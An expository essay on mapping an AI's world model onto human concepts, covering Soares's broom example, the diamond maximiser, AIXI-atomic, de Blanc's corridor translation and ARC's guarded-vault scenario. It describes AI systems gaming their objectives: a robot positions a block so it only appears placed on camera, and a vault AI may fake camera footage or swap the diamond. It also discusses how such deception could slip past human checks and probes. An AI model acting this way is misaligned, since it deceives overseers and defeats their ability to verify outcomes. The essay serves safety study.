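# Mapping an AI's World Model onto Human Concepts as a Condition for Safe Task-Directed AI

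## Tasks, world models and the reasons for wanting to read them

In AI safety research, ontology mapping means translating the contents of an AI's model of the world into concepts that people use. The translation is needed because an AI that acts has to predict the results of its actions, and it makes those predictions in whatever internal terms its training produced. Those terms may not match the ones its users think in. To know before the AI acts whether anyone will get hurt, a user needs a way to find "a person gets hurt" inside the AI's prediction, and nobody has a general method for doing this.

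Some researchers hold that a very capable AI is unsafe to use, even for small jobs, unless its world model can be mapped onto human concepts. Others think there are ways to do without the mapping. Much of the early writing on the question came in the mid-2010s from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make very capable AI do what its operators intend. The argument that the mapping is necessary starts from a fairly modest kind of AI that only does the jobs people give it.

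### An AI that just paints the cars

A task-directed AI is meant to carry out limited jobs set by its users, not to pursue open-ended goals of its own. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI that users can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across most fields at a human level or above.) Most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to just paint the cars. It should not paint everything in sight to be sure of covering every object that might count as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. Nor should it build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car, or run over people standing in the way. Even an instruction to change as little as possible could go wrong, since altering people's brains so that nobody notices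 the pink cars would, in a sense, keep the impact small.

Yudkowsky still thinks a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, the reference site that carried much of his work, gives four reasons. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the job, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. A job has an end, so more effort does not keep improving the result. The AI needs only enough ability for the job, which leaves room to restrict it. And describing a safe way to do one job might be simpler than describing everything people value. The page describes the gain as a possible step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that an AI that takes orders is a constant temptation to whoever gives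 them.

In the discussion below the page, Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), disputed the size of the gain. He compared the order-taking AI with one that predicts what order a person would give and acts on the prediction. He argued that taking real orders avoids only the errors in predicting people, and requires a human in every decision of any length. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. Neither had experiments to settle the disagreement. But an AI of either design has to predict the effects of its actions, so the question of how to read those predictions arises for both.

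### Where a side effect drops out of view

Limiting the job does not by itself limit what the AI does to finish it. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as MIRI's executive director, shows why with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program. The program goes through a loop:

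1. Propose an action, such as fetching another bucket.
2. Predict, using the world model, what would happen if the broom took that action.
3. Score the predicted outcome.
4. After going through as many actions as time allows, choose one with a high expected score.

Soares calls the choice a "sorta-argmax" because a real system cannot examine every possible action, so it picks a good one from those it has examined. The transcript on MIRI's site shows the score that Mickey gives the broom beside the score he would have given it if he had listed what he cares about.

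| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | no term | −10 |
| The result is funny | no term | +0.2 |
| Someone dies | no term | −1,000,000 |

Soares adds that the real list would be much longer. Suppose that stopping after the usual number of buckets leaves the cauldron full with a probability of 99.9% (Soares's figure), and that pouring all night raises this to 99.99% (an illustrative figure) but is certain to flood the workshop. The broom's expected scores are 0.999 for stopping and 0.9999 for pouring, so it pours all night. Mickey's scoring gives the same plans 0.999 and about −9. Although the broom's score can't exceed 1 and the task looked limited, a program that maximises the probability of success nearly always has a reason to add another bucket, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full"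 might mean slightly above the brim.

For the purposes of mapping, what matters is where the flood turns up in the loop. A good world model predicts it at step 2, because water on the floor follows from pouring past the brim. At step 3 the score does not depend on that part of the prediction. So the information that would have stopped the plan existed inside the system before the broom moved, and no one looked at it. (If the world model had failed to predict the flood, reading it would have been no use. A mapping can bring out only what the world model contains.)

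Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of writing the right objective from the problem of avoiding harm when the objective is imperfect. Reading the prediction would help with the second, because Mickey could veto the flood even if he hadn't thought to include floods in the score.

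There is also some reason to expect the prediction to be more accurate than the score. Soares points out that errors in the world model tend to lower the system's score, which creates pressure to correct them. An error in the goal creates no such pressure, because the system is scored by that same goal.

### The terms

A world model is the part of an AI that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. Engineers may build it as a separate component, or it may exist only implicitly in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A commuter who leaves early because rain slows traffic is using a world model too. A world model has to represent many latent variables, which are quantities that we cannot observe directly and have to infer from what we can observe, as a doctor infers an infection from a temperature and a blood count.

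An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to describe the world. For example, a bank statement and a family budget can both correctly describe the same month's spending, though the statement lists it by payee, date and amount and the budget divides it into rent, food, clothes and presents.

An ontology mapping is a rule that translates states of the AI's world model into statements in a human ontology while preserving truth. For the family, it would be a rule for turning the bank statement into the budget. The rule preserves truth if a correct bank statement yields "we spent 400 on food" only when the family did spend 400 on food. A single supermarket payment that covered groceries and a birthday present causes a problem, because it is one item on the bank statement but two in the budget. This is an ontology mismatch, which means that the two ontologies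 do not line up item by item. Some mismatches are only a matter of arrangement, and a better rule can resolve them. But no rule can recover the split between food and presents, because the bank statement doesn't record it.

A multi-level world model describes the same things at several levels of detail and moves between them. Someone booking a holiday thinks of "the flight" when choosing dates, and of gates, queues and bag sizes on the day. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* expects a realistic AI to model an aeroplane this way, using wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. A mapping has to find the same human concept at whichever level the AI is using. When the page was written, its author knew of no proposal for doing probability theory over such models, even with unlimited computing power.

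The problem in this page's title is finding, in a world model whose form nobody knew in advance, the things that a goal or question refers to. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that this covers many problems of unequal difficulty, and that changes in the level of detail are one broad class of them. If that is right, a method that works for one kind of mismatch may not work for another.

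### The argument

With these terms, the case for the mapping runs as follows.

1. A task-directed AI chooses actions by their predicted consequences, and its world model represents those consequences in the AI's ontology.
2. People judge whether consequences are acceptable in a human ontology.
3. Nothing guarantees that the two ontologies line up item by item.
4. So people can judge the predicted consequences only with a mapping from the AI's ontology to the human one.
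5. Using the AI safely requires judging the predicted consequences before it acts.
6. So using the AI safely requires such a mapping.

Premise 1 holds for any system that plans. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives the example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips, whose model of the world has to include paperclips because its goal is defined in terms of them. The essay adds that people understand very little about what it would mean for a model to represent paperclips at all. The argument would not apply to a system that reacted by trained habit, without predicting anything.

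Premise 3 is the one that experiments can test. If trained systems turned out to divide the world into concepts much as people do, step 4 would still be true, but the mapping would take little work. Step 4 also does not require anybody to write the mapping down, because an AI that described its predictions truthfully in English would already be performing it.

Showing people the camera images that the AI predicts is not enough to avoid step 4. Images need no translation, but they contain only what the camera would record. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* starts from a scenario in which an AI guards a vault and the predicted future looks good on screen but is actually bad.

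The main dispute is over premise 5. Rival approaches would restrict what the AI can do, or train it on human judgements of its actions, without reading its predictions. The premise is most convincing for irreversible mistakes.

### Three things people want the mapping for

Researchers who say that safe AI needs a mapping from the AI's world model to human concepts want it for different purposes, and these purposes have very different requirements.

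Stating the task is the least demanding of these purposes, because it requires a mapping for only a few concepts. *Task identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as communicating the next job to the AI and identifying which outcomes fulfil it. Suppose a user holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this". The AI receives only a grid of pixels. The example fits the goal of putting more pink pixels in front of the webcam, and also the goal of getting people to take pictures of cars. The intended goal concerns cars, which are latent variables behind the pixels, so the goal has to be tied to those variables.

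Commenting on Yudkowsky's pink-cars page, Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. She and her colleagues demonstrated a task to a robot (he thought it was putting a block into a slot), trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to bring about what it would recognise as success. The robot placed the block so that it looked on camera as if it were in the slot, when it was far away. Christiano believed that adding data on the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem. This fits his view that ordinary learning can deal with most such failures, but the fix depended on engineers who could see for themselves where the block was.

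Checking a plan takes more than a good concept of the goal. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* requires the AI to identify outcomes in which it has done the task, find a way to reach one without bad side effects, and let the user verify that the plan is acceptable. The user needs to be told about consequences they didn't mention in the request, such as the paint being poisonous. An AI could have an excellent concept of a pink car and still produce plans whose side effects nobody could read.

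Soares wanted something harder still, which was to verify what the system is optimising. He thought the most important part of the alignment problem was designing systems so that people can "crack open the hood" and confirm whether the internal targets match the ones that training selected for. He argued from evolution. Natural selection optimised brains for genetic fitness alone, but people ended up valuing love, good food and beauty, which had correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment. The use of birth control shows how far those values have since diverged from fitness. Soares expected a system trained as a black box to develop a goal that similarly tracks the intended one in training but diverges from it in some new environments, or when the system has many more options. Checking its plans in familiar conditions would then give no warning. The evolutionary case shows that this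 can happen, but a single case is little evidence of how often it would happen in machines.

Soares says in a footnote that people sometimes call this "transparency", but he prefers "understanding". He thought standard research on algorithmic transparency was not addressing the problem. He wanted insight into the cognitive work a system does and how that work relates to its objectives. An engineer can print every weight of a network without gaining that insight. *Beyond Pattern Matching* makes a similar point about language models, using the vision scientist David Marr's idea that one can describe a system well at one level and still find it obscure at another. The training objective and hardware arithmetic of these models are clear, but neither determines the algorithm in between. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses "transparency" more broadly than Soares did, to cover interpretability research,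 building more transparent agents from black-box parts, and moving to some other kind of AI altogether.

A mapping would serve only part of Soares's purpose, because it could tell people what an internal target refers to, but they would first have to find the target. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, is more hopeful and imagines tools that can read and edit an AI's world model but no other part of the AI. Ruthenis suggests that, on an optimistic view, this could be a fairly direct route to a "minimum viable product" for alignment. This claim, that the mapping would nearly suffice, could be false even if the mapping is necessary.

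### What a usable mapping has to do

A mapping could exist but be too poor to rely on. The uses above imply five requirements for the mapping, and each suggests a test for the evidence.

1. It has to be accurate. When the world model is right, the statements that come out must be true. A tester needs to know the truth independently, and needs cases in which a human onlooker would be mistaken, because a mapping that merely reproduced the onlooker's beliefs would pass all the others.

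2. It has to cover what matters. A mapping that finds cars and pink paint is enough to state Yudkowsky's task and no help against poisonous paint. For plan checking, the telling cases are consequences that nobody listed beforehand.

3. It has to hold in new situations. Yudkowsky describes a set of photographs in which the camouflaged tanks all happen to appear on sunny days and the empty forests on cloudy ones. A rule fitted to these photographs might detect tanks or might detect brightness, and only a tank on a cloudy day will show which.

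4. It has to survive further learning. Arbital warns that programmers who locate a concept by inspecting the model might have to inspect it again after every shift in the AI's ontology. This is the difficulty behind the diamond maximiser, an imagined AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The direct test is to fit a mapping, train the AI further, and try the old mapping on the new model.

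5. It has to withstand a planner's search. Soares compares alignment to computer security, where an attacker may find a dozen harmless-looking flaws and chain them together. A low error rate is little comfort here. Suppose the mapping passes one harmful plan in 10,000 as harmless, and the planner goes through a million harmful plans that all score better than any safe one. About a hundred get past the check, and the planner takes the best of them. The search need not be clever, either. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who set a simple evolutionary program to produce an oscillating circuit. It turned the circuit tracks into a radio and played back a signal from the test equipment. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples cannot measure this kind of robustness, so a tester has to set an optimiser looking for the states that the mapping gets wrong.

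## Thought experiments on goals when the world model changes

When programmers write a goal for an AI, the goal refers to things in the AI's world model, and the AI changes that model as it learns. Early work on ontology mapping was about how the goal could keep its meaning through these changes. A user who wants to read the AI's plan has nearly the same problem. "Make diamonds" and "warn me if anyone gets hurt" both require finding a human concept in a model that may have changed since anyone last looked at it. The early work consists of thought experiments and one small calculation.

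### A simple goal and an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and he counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon. A history of the universe scores higher the more time its carbon atoms spend in that arrangement. An earlier version of the page had three in place of four, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, queried it. (Carbon atoms that each bond to three others make graphite.)

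Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics and chemistry already define it, so the goal avoids the problem of specifying what people value. Any difficulty that remains must have another cause. He allowed unlimited computing power for a similar reason. If nobody can write the program even for an impossibly large computer, faster hardware won't solve the problem. In the simplest version, the computer also sits outside the world it acts on, so the program never has to reason about itself, and it meets no other agents like it. Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty would be finding the diamonds in the world model. In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

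### Why AIXI has nowhere to look up "diamond"

With unlimited computing power, the natural starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and puts out the observations and rewards that should follow. AIXI gives simple programs more weight at the start, and then at each step it:

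1. shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the latest observation and reward correctly,
2. works out the future reward that the weighted programs predict for each action, and
3. takes the action with the highest expected reward.

To turn AIXI into a diamond maximiser, we would have to replace the predicted reward with the predicted amount of diamond. The predicted reward is easy to find because every program has to output it, along with the predicted webcam picture, in a fixed format. If a program represents diamonds at all, it does so somewhere in its working memory, in a format that nobody chose.

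Arbital's extreme example is a program that predicts what the webcam will show by simulating a large universe in which a very intelligent civilisation evolves and tries to guess AIXI's next observation. To read off the amount of diamond, we would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thinking, and hope it had worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI.

Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not solve this, because it could build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures. (The vault scenario from ARC depends on the same gap between a picture and the thing in it.)

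### An agent whose hypotheses contain only atoms

AIXI's trouble comes from allowing any program as a hypothesis, so an obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses in a format we can read. The technical tutorial *ontology identification* tries this with an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know physics as of about 1910. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the goal in one line, as a count of the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects.

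The tutorial generously assumes that the simulated atoms reproduce everything the programmers have ever observed, and that the agent knows how to predict a webcam picture from a simulated universe. Problems arise when the agent learns something the programmers didn't know.

1. The agent sees an experiment, such as nuclear fission, whose result depends on what is inside an atom.
2. None of its hypotheses contains protons or quantum fields as basic parts, so it can't conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons.
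3. It has to explain the result with classical atoms. The simplest explanation is probably an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the webcam.
4. On this explanation, everything the agent can see is data inside the simulation, and contains no type-6 objects. The only carbon is in the universe outside, where the computer stands.
5. The agent therefore chooses its actions for their effect on diamonds in that outer universe.

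It is unclear what the agent would then do, but real diamonds no longer affect its choices. Its predictions stay excellent because the simulated physics is correct, so programmers who tested only the predictions would find nothing wrong.

Adding better hypotheses doesn't fix this if the scoring rule stays the same. Suppose the agent can also consider universes made of quarks, and the rule returns 0 for them because it finds no type-6 objects. Say the agent gives these universes a probability of 0.999999 and gives the giant atomic computer the remaining 0.000001 (illustrative figures). The expected score of an action is then

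0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (expected diamond outside the computer).

The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so only the second term affects its choices. An agent that scores all quark universes equally therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain they do not exist.

### The rebinding problem

When chemists learned about nuclei, they kept talking about carbon and took the word to mean atoms with six protons. We would like the agent to reinterpret the terms in its utility function, the rule that assigns scores to outcomes, in the same way. The utility rebinding problem is how to get an AI to do this in general. According to Arbital's page on the problem, no candidate formula was known when the page was written.

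Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take on the value that X had. In its example, a species values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that warmth never existed and value nothing in its place, or that warmth was real all along and is made of moving particles.

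Both positions are consistent, so an agent cannot use consistency to choose between them. Neither someone who has stopped valuing warmth nor someone who values the moving particles has a reason to change what they value. The argument for the default relies on what people find sensible when they are still undecided, and an AI would follow the default only if its designers had built it in.

The default also assumes that someone has worked out what X consists of. This is fairly easy for heat, since we can picture how vibrating molecules would melt ice or pass their motion to a colder object, but much harder for a thought or a wish.

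### De Blanc's translation between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to calculate the translation four years before the diamond problem. The agent starts with a model, O₀, that its programmers understand, and a utility function, U, that they wrote for that model. It then adopts a more accurate model, O₁, over which U is undefined.

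Both are finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Each model therefore consists of a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and a table A of probabilities for the sensor readings.

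The method looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. Given φ, the goal is easy to carry over. The new utility function is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of the old utilities under its distribution. In effect, φ is an ontology mapping, with the programmers' model as the human ontology.

φ should meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of their states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a match. De Blanc expected the structures to be similar because both models describe the same reality.

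To measure closeness, he adds a second map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. Start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, take an action there, and translate the result back. This detour should give the same prediction as taking the action in the new model directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. So the method picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

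Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, added up over the columns of each table. When the true outcome is certain, the divergence for that column is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the detour gives to the true outcome. That is zero if *q* is 1 and infinite if *q* is 0. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables, so the version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

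#### The corridor

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, found several local optima, and kept the best. The table gives the φ he found and two goals carried over with it. De Blanc did not try the second goal, standing in the old square 2, which is added here.

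| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "old square 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, and the agent should stand on the fifth square. The sensor terms rule out stopping at the fourth square, which de Blanc had considered slightly plausible because the corridor is longer than expected. If new square 4 translated entirely to old square 4, the old model would predict the "right end" reading there with certainty. The true reading is "neither end", so the divergence would be infinite.

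The fit is poor for the middle square. Stepping right from it leads to new square 4 with certainty. On the detour, the middle square becomes old square 2 or 3 with probability about a half each, and the step then leads to old square 3 or 4. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ takes old square 3 back to new square 4 with probability 0.715, so the detour gives the true outcome a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. That adds −ln 0.36, about 1.02, to the total. Translated there and back without a step, the middle square returns as itself with probability 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36, so De Blanc's statement that the round trip nearly recovers the starting information is generous for this square.

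When a goal involves the middle square, the agent's choice is arbitrary. Suppose the agent wants to stand in old square 2 and must choose between a sure move to the middle square and a gamble with a 50% chance of reaching new square 2 and no value otherwise. The sure move is worth 0.503 and the gamble 0.5, so the agent goes to the middle. But the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of de Blanc's φ gets the same total. With that map, the middle square is worth 0.496 and the agent takes the gamble. Nothing about the corridor or the goal favours either map, so the agent's choice depends on which one the search happened to stop at.

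The quantity being minimised also doesn't include U. It penalises lost predictive accuracy whether or not the goal depends on the lost distinction, so the translation could lose a distinction that matters enormously to the programmers but hardly affects the predictions. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc. It needs too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths or changes to the agent's sensors. Still, it shows that part of the translation can be calculated from the models' structure alone, without anybody knowing what the new states mean.

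### A cheaper description is enough

A realistic AI can't track every atom, so it needs a multi-level world model, which offers some hope for rebinding. If the AI has a concept of diamond as hard, sparkly stuff, separate from its theory of what the stuff is made of, the goal can refer to that upper-level concept. When the AI learns about nuclei, its theory changes but the goal still refers to the same concept. The tutorial suggests telling the AI to value whatever the sparkly stuff turns out to be at the lower level, with a weighting over the candidates.

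The mathematics of multi-level world models was still missing when Arbital's page was written. According to the page, even a theory of two-level models with a meaningful way to switch between levels would be major progress. Formal treatments of models with several levels have appeared since.

Limited computing power also makes the problem arise earlier. A realistic AI keeps looking for ways to represent what it already knows that take less computation, and any of these can break the link to a goal, even if the AI's physics stays the same and it corrects no mistake. For example, an AI that has been listing the roughly 10²² carbon atoms in a one-carat diamond might replace the whole list with a single record of a diamond lattice of a certain size and shape. The record is accurate and far more convenient, but it contains no type-6 objects, so AIXI-atomic's scoring rule would count no diamond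 in it.

The tutorial gives a case closer to present practice. A programmer shows the AI graphite and diamonds on the webcam, notes which parts of the world model respond, and takes those to be the concept of carbon. The AI then revises its representation to use less computation, and the programmer has to start again. In the tutorial's account, the problem would therefore arise long before an AI does original physics. An AI whose representation never changed would avoid the problem. Arbital's page lists it among those that a limited, task-directed AI is more likely to avoid in practice, because the programmers might keep up with the changes or most changes might not affect the important levels.

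### Ways to bind a goal

One proposal is to require hypotheses to take a readable form, but with looser constraints than in AIXI-atomic. For example, every hypothesis could be a network of causes and effects with an explicit list of categories. If the world contains diamonds, the best hypothesis will hopefully have a category for them, say number 803,844, that a program could find. But a language rich enough to describe any world can also describe a computer running some other program, so the best hypothesis might be a readable description of a computer whose contents nobody can read. AIXI-atomic failed in this way even though its hypotheses were much more tightly constrained.

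A second proposal is to search the model for something that fits a description. Carbon would be anything with six parts of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, and diamond would be carbon bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search after every change to the model, so nobody would need to know how the new model represents diamond. This works only if the programmers understand the representation well enough to guess what diamond would look like in it. Several things may also fit the description.

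The third route is to show the AI labelled pictures and have it pursue whatever causes them. The cause of a picture of a diamond could be the light reaching the camera, the diamond itself, or the geological pressure that formed it. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* adds a difficulty that gets worse as the AI gets more capable. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Once, she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. A theory about what makes the button go down explains that label better than any theory about strawberries. A sufficiently intelligent AI that looks for the best predictor of the labels will therefore adopt the theory about the button. Its own experiments will support that theory, because a convincing plastic strawberry also gets the button pressed.

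One remedy the page considers is for the AI to stay close to the examples, buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another is for its designers to forbid the concept of a strawberry from depending on a model of the person at the button. But the concept might still include such a model, represented as a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a toy test that would give a learning program the ability to fool its own senses and check that it still pursues the real object.

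The last proposal is for the AI to ask its programmers when it is unsure what a goal refers to. This fits well with task-directed AI, which already relies on asking questions. But the AI must first identify the programmers in its model, and its concept of them can also stop matching anything there. If its goals describe programmers as made of fundamental carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will find no programmers to ask. According to the tutorial, this failure could disable the mechanism for recovering from failures.

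A commenter on Arbital's page thought this objection misplaced, because an AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could apply the same learning again, and its idea of a programmer would probably adjust along with its physics. A follow-up comment six months later said that Nick Bostrom had independently made much the same response, and that the difficulty looked like an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write goals by hand. This is a strong reply to AIXI-atomic, where the failure came from a hand-written rule. But it relies on learning what words refer to from observations, which leaves the problem of the strawberry and the button unsolved.

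### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Even an AI that knew exactly how its old and new models were related would still have to make some choices. Almost all carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. Their instruction doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts, and the AI can't find out what they would have preferred by learning more physics.

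The tutorial's other example is a chimpanzee, whose classification matters more to people than a diamond's. Someone who has met only people and rocks can easily sort everything into persons and non-persons. Once we describe people by their abilities and the parts of their brains, a creature can have some of these and lack others. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it lacks recursive language. We may know all the facts about its brain and still have to decide how much the chimpanzee matters morally. Anyone who writes a rule redefining "person" in terms of brains is making that decision, whether or not they notice.

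A method like de Blanc's would in effect decide whether a chimpanzee counts as a person by how well its behaviour fits the predictions for a person, and few people would accept that as the reason. Plan checking has the same difficulty. If a plan harms a chimpanzee, "no person gets hurt" may be true under one reading of "person" and false under another. A user who hears only the verdict can't tell that the mapping involved a moral choice. Arbital's page suggests separating a formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, and having the AI ask about the rest.

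### Several problems of unequal difficulty

Rao Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, sorts the cases by what an AI would need to solve them. In the easiest cases, a "bridge law" connects the old category to a new one, as the molecular theory of heat does, and an AI could find the connection by gathering more evidence. Cases are harder when many different arrangements produce the same thing. Pain can come from different patterns of brain activity, and blue eyes from different combinations of genes, so no single law covers every case. The hardest cases are changes of theory that leave no direct equivalent. Newton and Einstein both use the word "mass", but on Pärnpuu's reading of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend the two concepts have no logical connection, and an AI would have to understand both theories to carry a goal across. De Blanc's assumption that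 old and new models have similar structures suits the easy cases best.

In other cases, the context changes but the level of detail stays the same. Pärnpuu reworks the corridor into a four-by-four grid in which the agent can only move left and right along the second row. Its goal is still to reach the right end. Suppose the top row turns out to have a fifth square. The agent can reach the end of its own row but not the far edge of the grid, and the original goal doesn't specify which one counts. Social change can have a similar effect. A medical AI that defines humans as purely biological organisms might harm a patient with extensive implants.

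It also matters to users whether they would notice a change in the AI's goals. Pärnpuu reproduces AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking, by danger, of what might happen to those goals in such a crisis. Armstrong rates a completely scrambled goal as very dangerous if the AI can still act on it, though people may be able to detect the change. He rates a goal that picks up a lot of noise as the most dangerous, because that is difficult to detect.

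### How much of this applies to trained networks

AIXI and AIXI-atomic show that a model can predict perfectly well without having any findable place for "diamond", and that a precise goal in one ontology does not determine its translation into another. One imagined case is enough to refute the claim that finding concepts and translating goals must always succeed, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail in trained networks. AIXI draws its hypotheses from all possible programs, while training produces a much narrower range of models, often from data that people made. Those models may tend to contain concepts like ours.

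Trained networks also have no line of code that counts carbon atoms. The essay *what i mean by alignment is in large part about making* says the diamond problem was meant to draw attention to the challenge of organising an AI's thinking around something like a "goal slot", and predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangled mess without one. In such a system, whatever serves as a goal might change along with the concepts, for better or worse. Pärnpuu allows that neural networks may solve the problem implicitly, without any discrete part that stands for a category, and notes that human brains cope with changes of ontology in many circumstances.

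Even if a network solved the problem for itself, people would still need a way to read its predictions. Suppose they train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen property from the network's internal activations, to detect whether a person gets hurt. Like AIXI-atomic's scoring rule, the probe is a fixed rule that people fitted to one version of a representation. If further training reorganises the representation, the probe may stop detecting injuries even though the network still distinguishes injured people from safe ones.

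## Thought experiments and a theorem on getting true answers about hidden facts

People can use an AI's world model without writing any goal in the model's terms, by having the AI predict what a plan would do, asking questions about the prediction, and judging the answers themselves. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu framed the problem this way in ARC's December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is about how to train a model to report what it knows about events its users cannot see.

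Asking an AI questions avoids part of the rebinding problem. A diamond maximiser has to carry its goal through every change in its model of physics, whereas a user who wants to know whether the diamond is still on its pedestal keeps the goal herself and can ask again after each change. Her question is also about a plain fact, so nobody has to specify what people value. But she needs the answer to be true even when she can't check it.

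### The guarded vault

In ARC's example, a diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. An AI operates the vault with the same kind of loop as Soares's broom, carrying out a sequence of actions whose predicted result gets a high score. Its world model is a predictor that takes the latest camera footage and the actions a planner proposes, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. Another model, trained on human judgements, scores how good this footage looks.

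A person can follow the simplest sequences of actions, such as shutting a door in front of a thief, but most are far too complicated to follow. The search may find one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The predicted footage would look perfect and get a high score.

The owner could install more cameras. ARC thinks using many independent sensors is sensible but doesn't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might get around them all. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own vault.

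ARC would rather use what the predictor already knows. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after the camera has stopped showing the room presumably represents the tampering somewhere. But a crude predictor that always forecast an undisturbed diamond would also get the faked footage right, by accident. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign it looks for is a feature of the computation that improves the predictions by reliably tracking the hidden fact.

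A reporter is a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. If it answers "no" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, she can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes that people can label with confidence. In these scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, and when it tampers with the camera, anyone can notice. The engineers hope the reporter will keep giving true answers when a stronger AI does things nobody can understand.

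### Two reporters with the same marks

This training could produce two very different reporters, and some notation makes the difference exact. The human world model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the footage each history would produce. The AI's world model has its own S′, P′ and O′. The histories in S might describe solid objects moving about, and those in S′ small parts that flow from one object to another, so the two sets need have nothing in common. But O and O′ both lead to the same set of observations, because a person and an AI can watch the same footage. (The vault's actions count as part of what both observe.)

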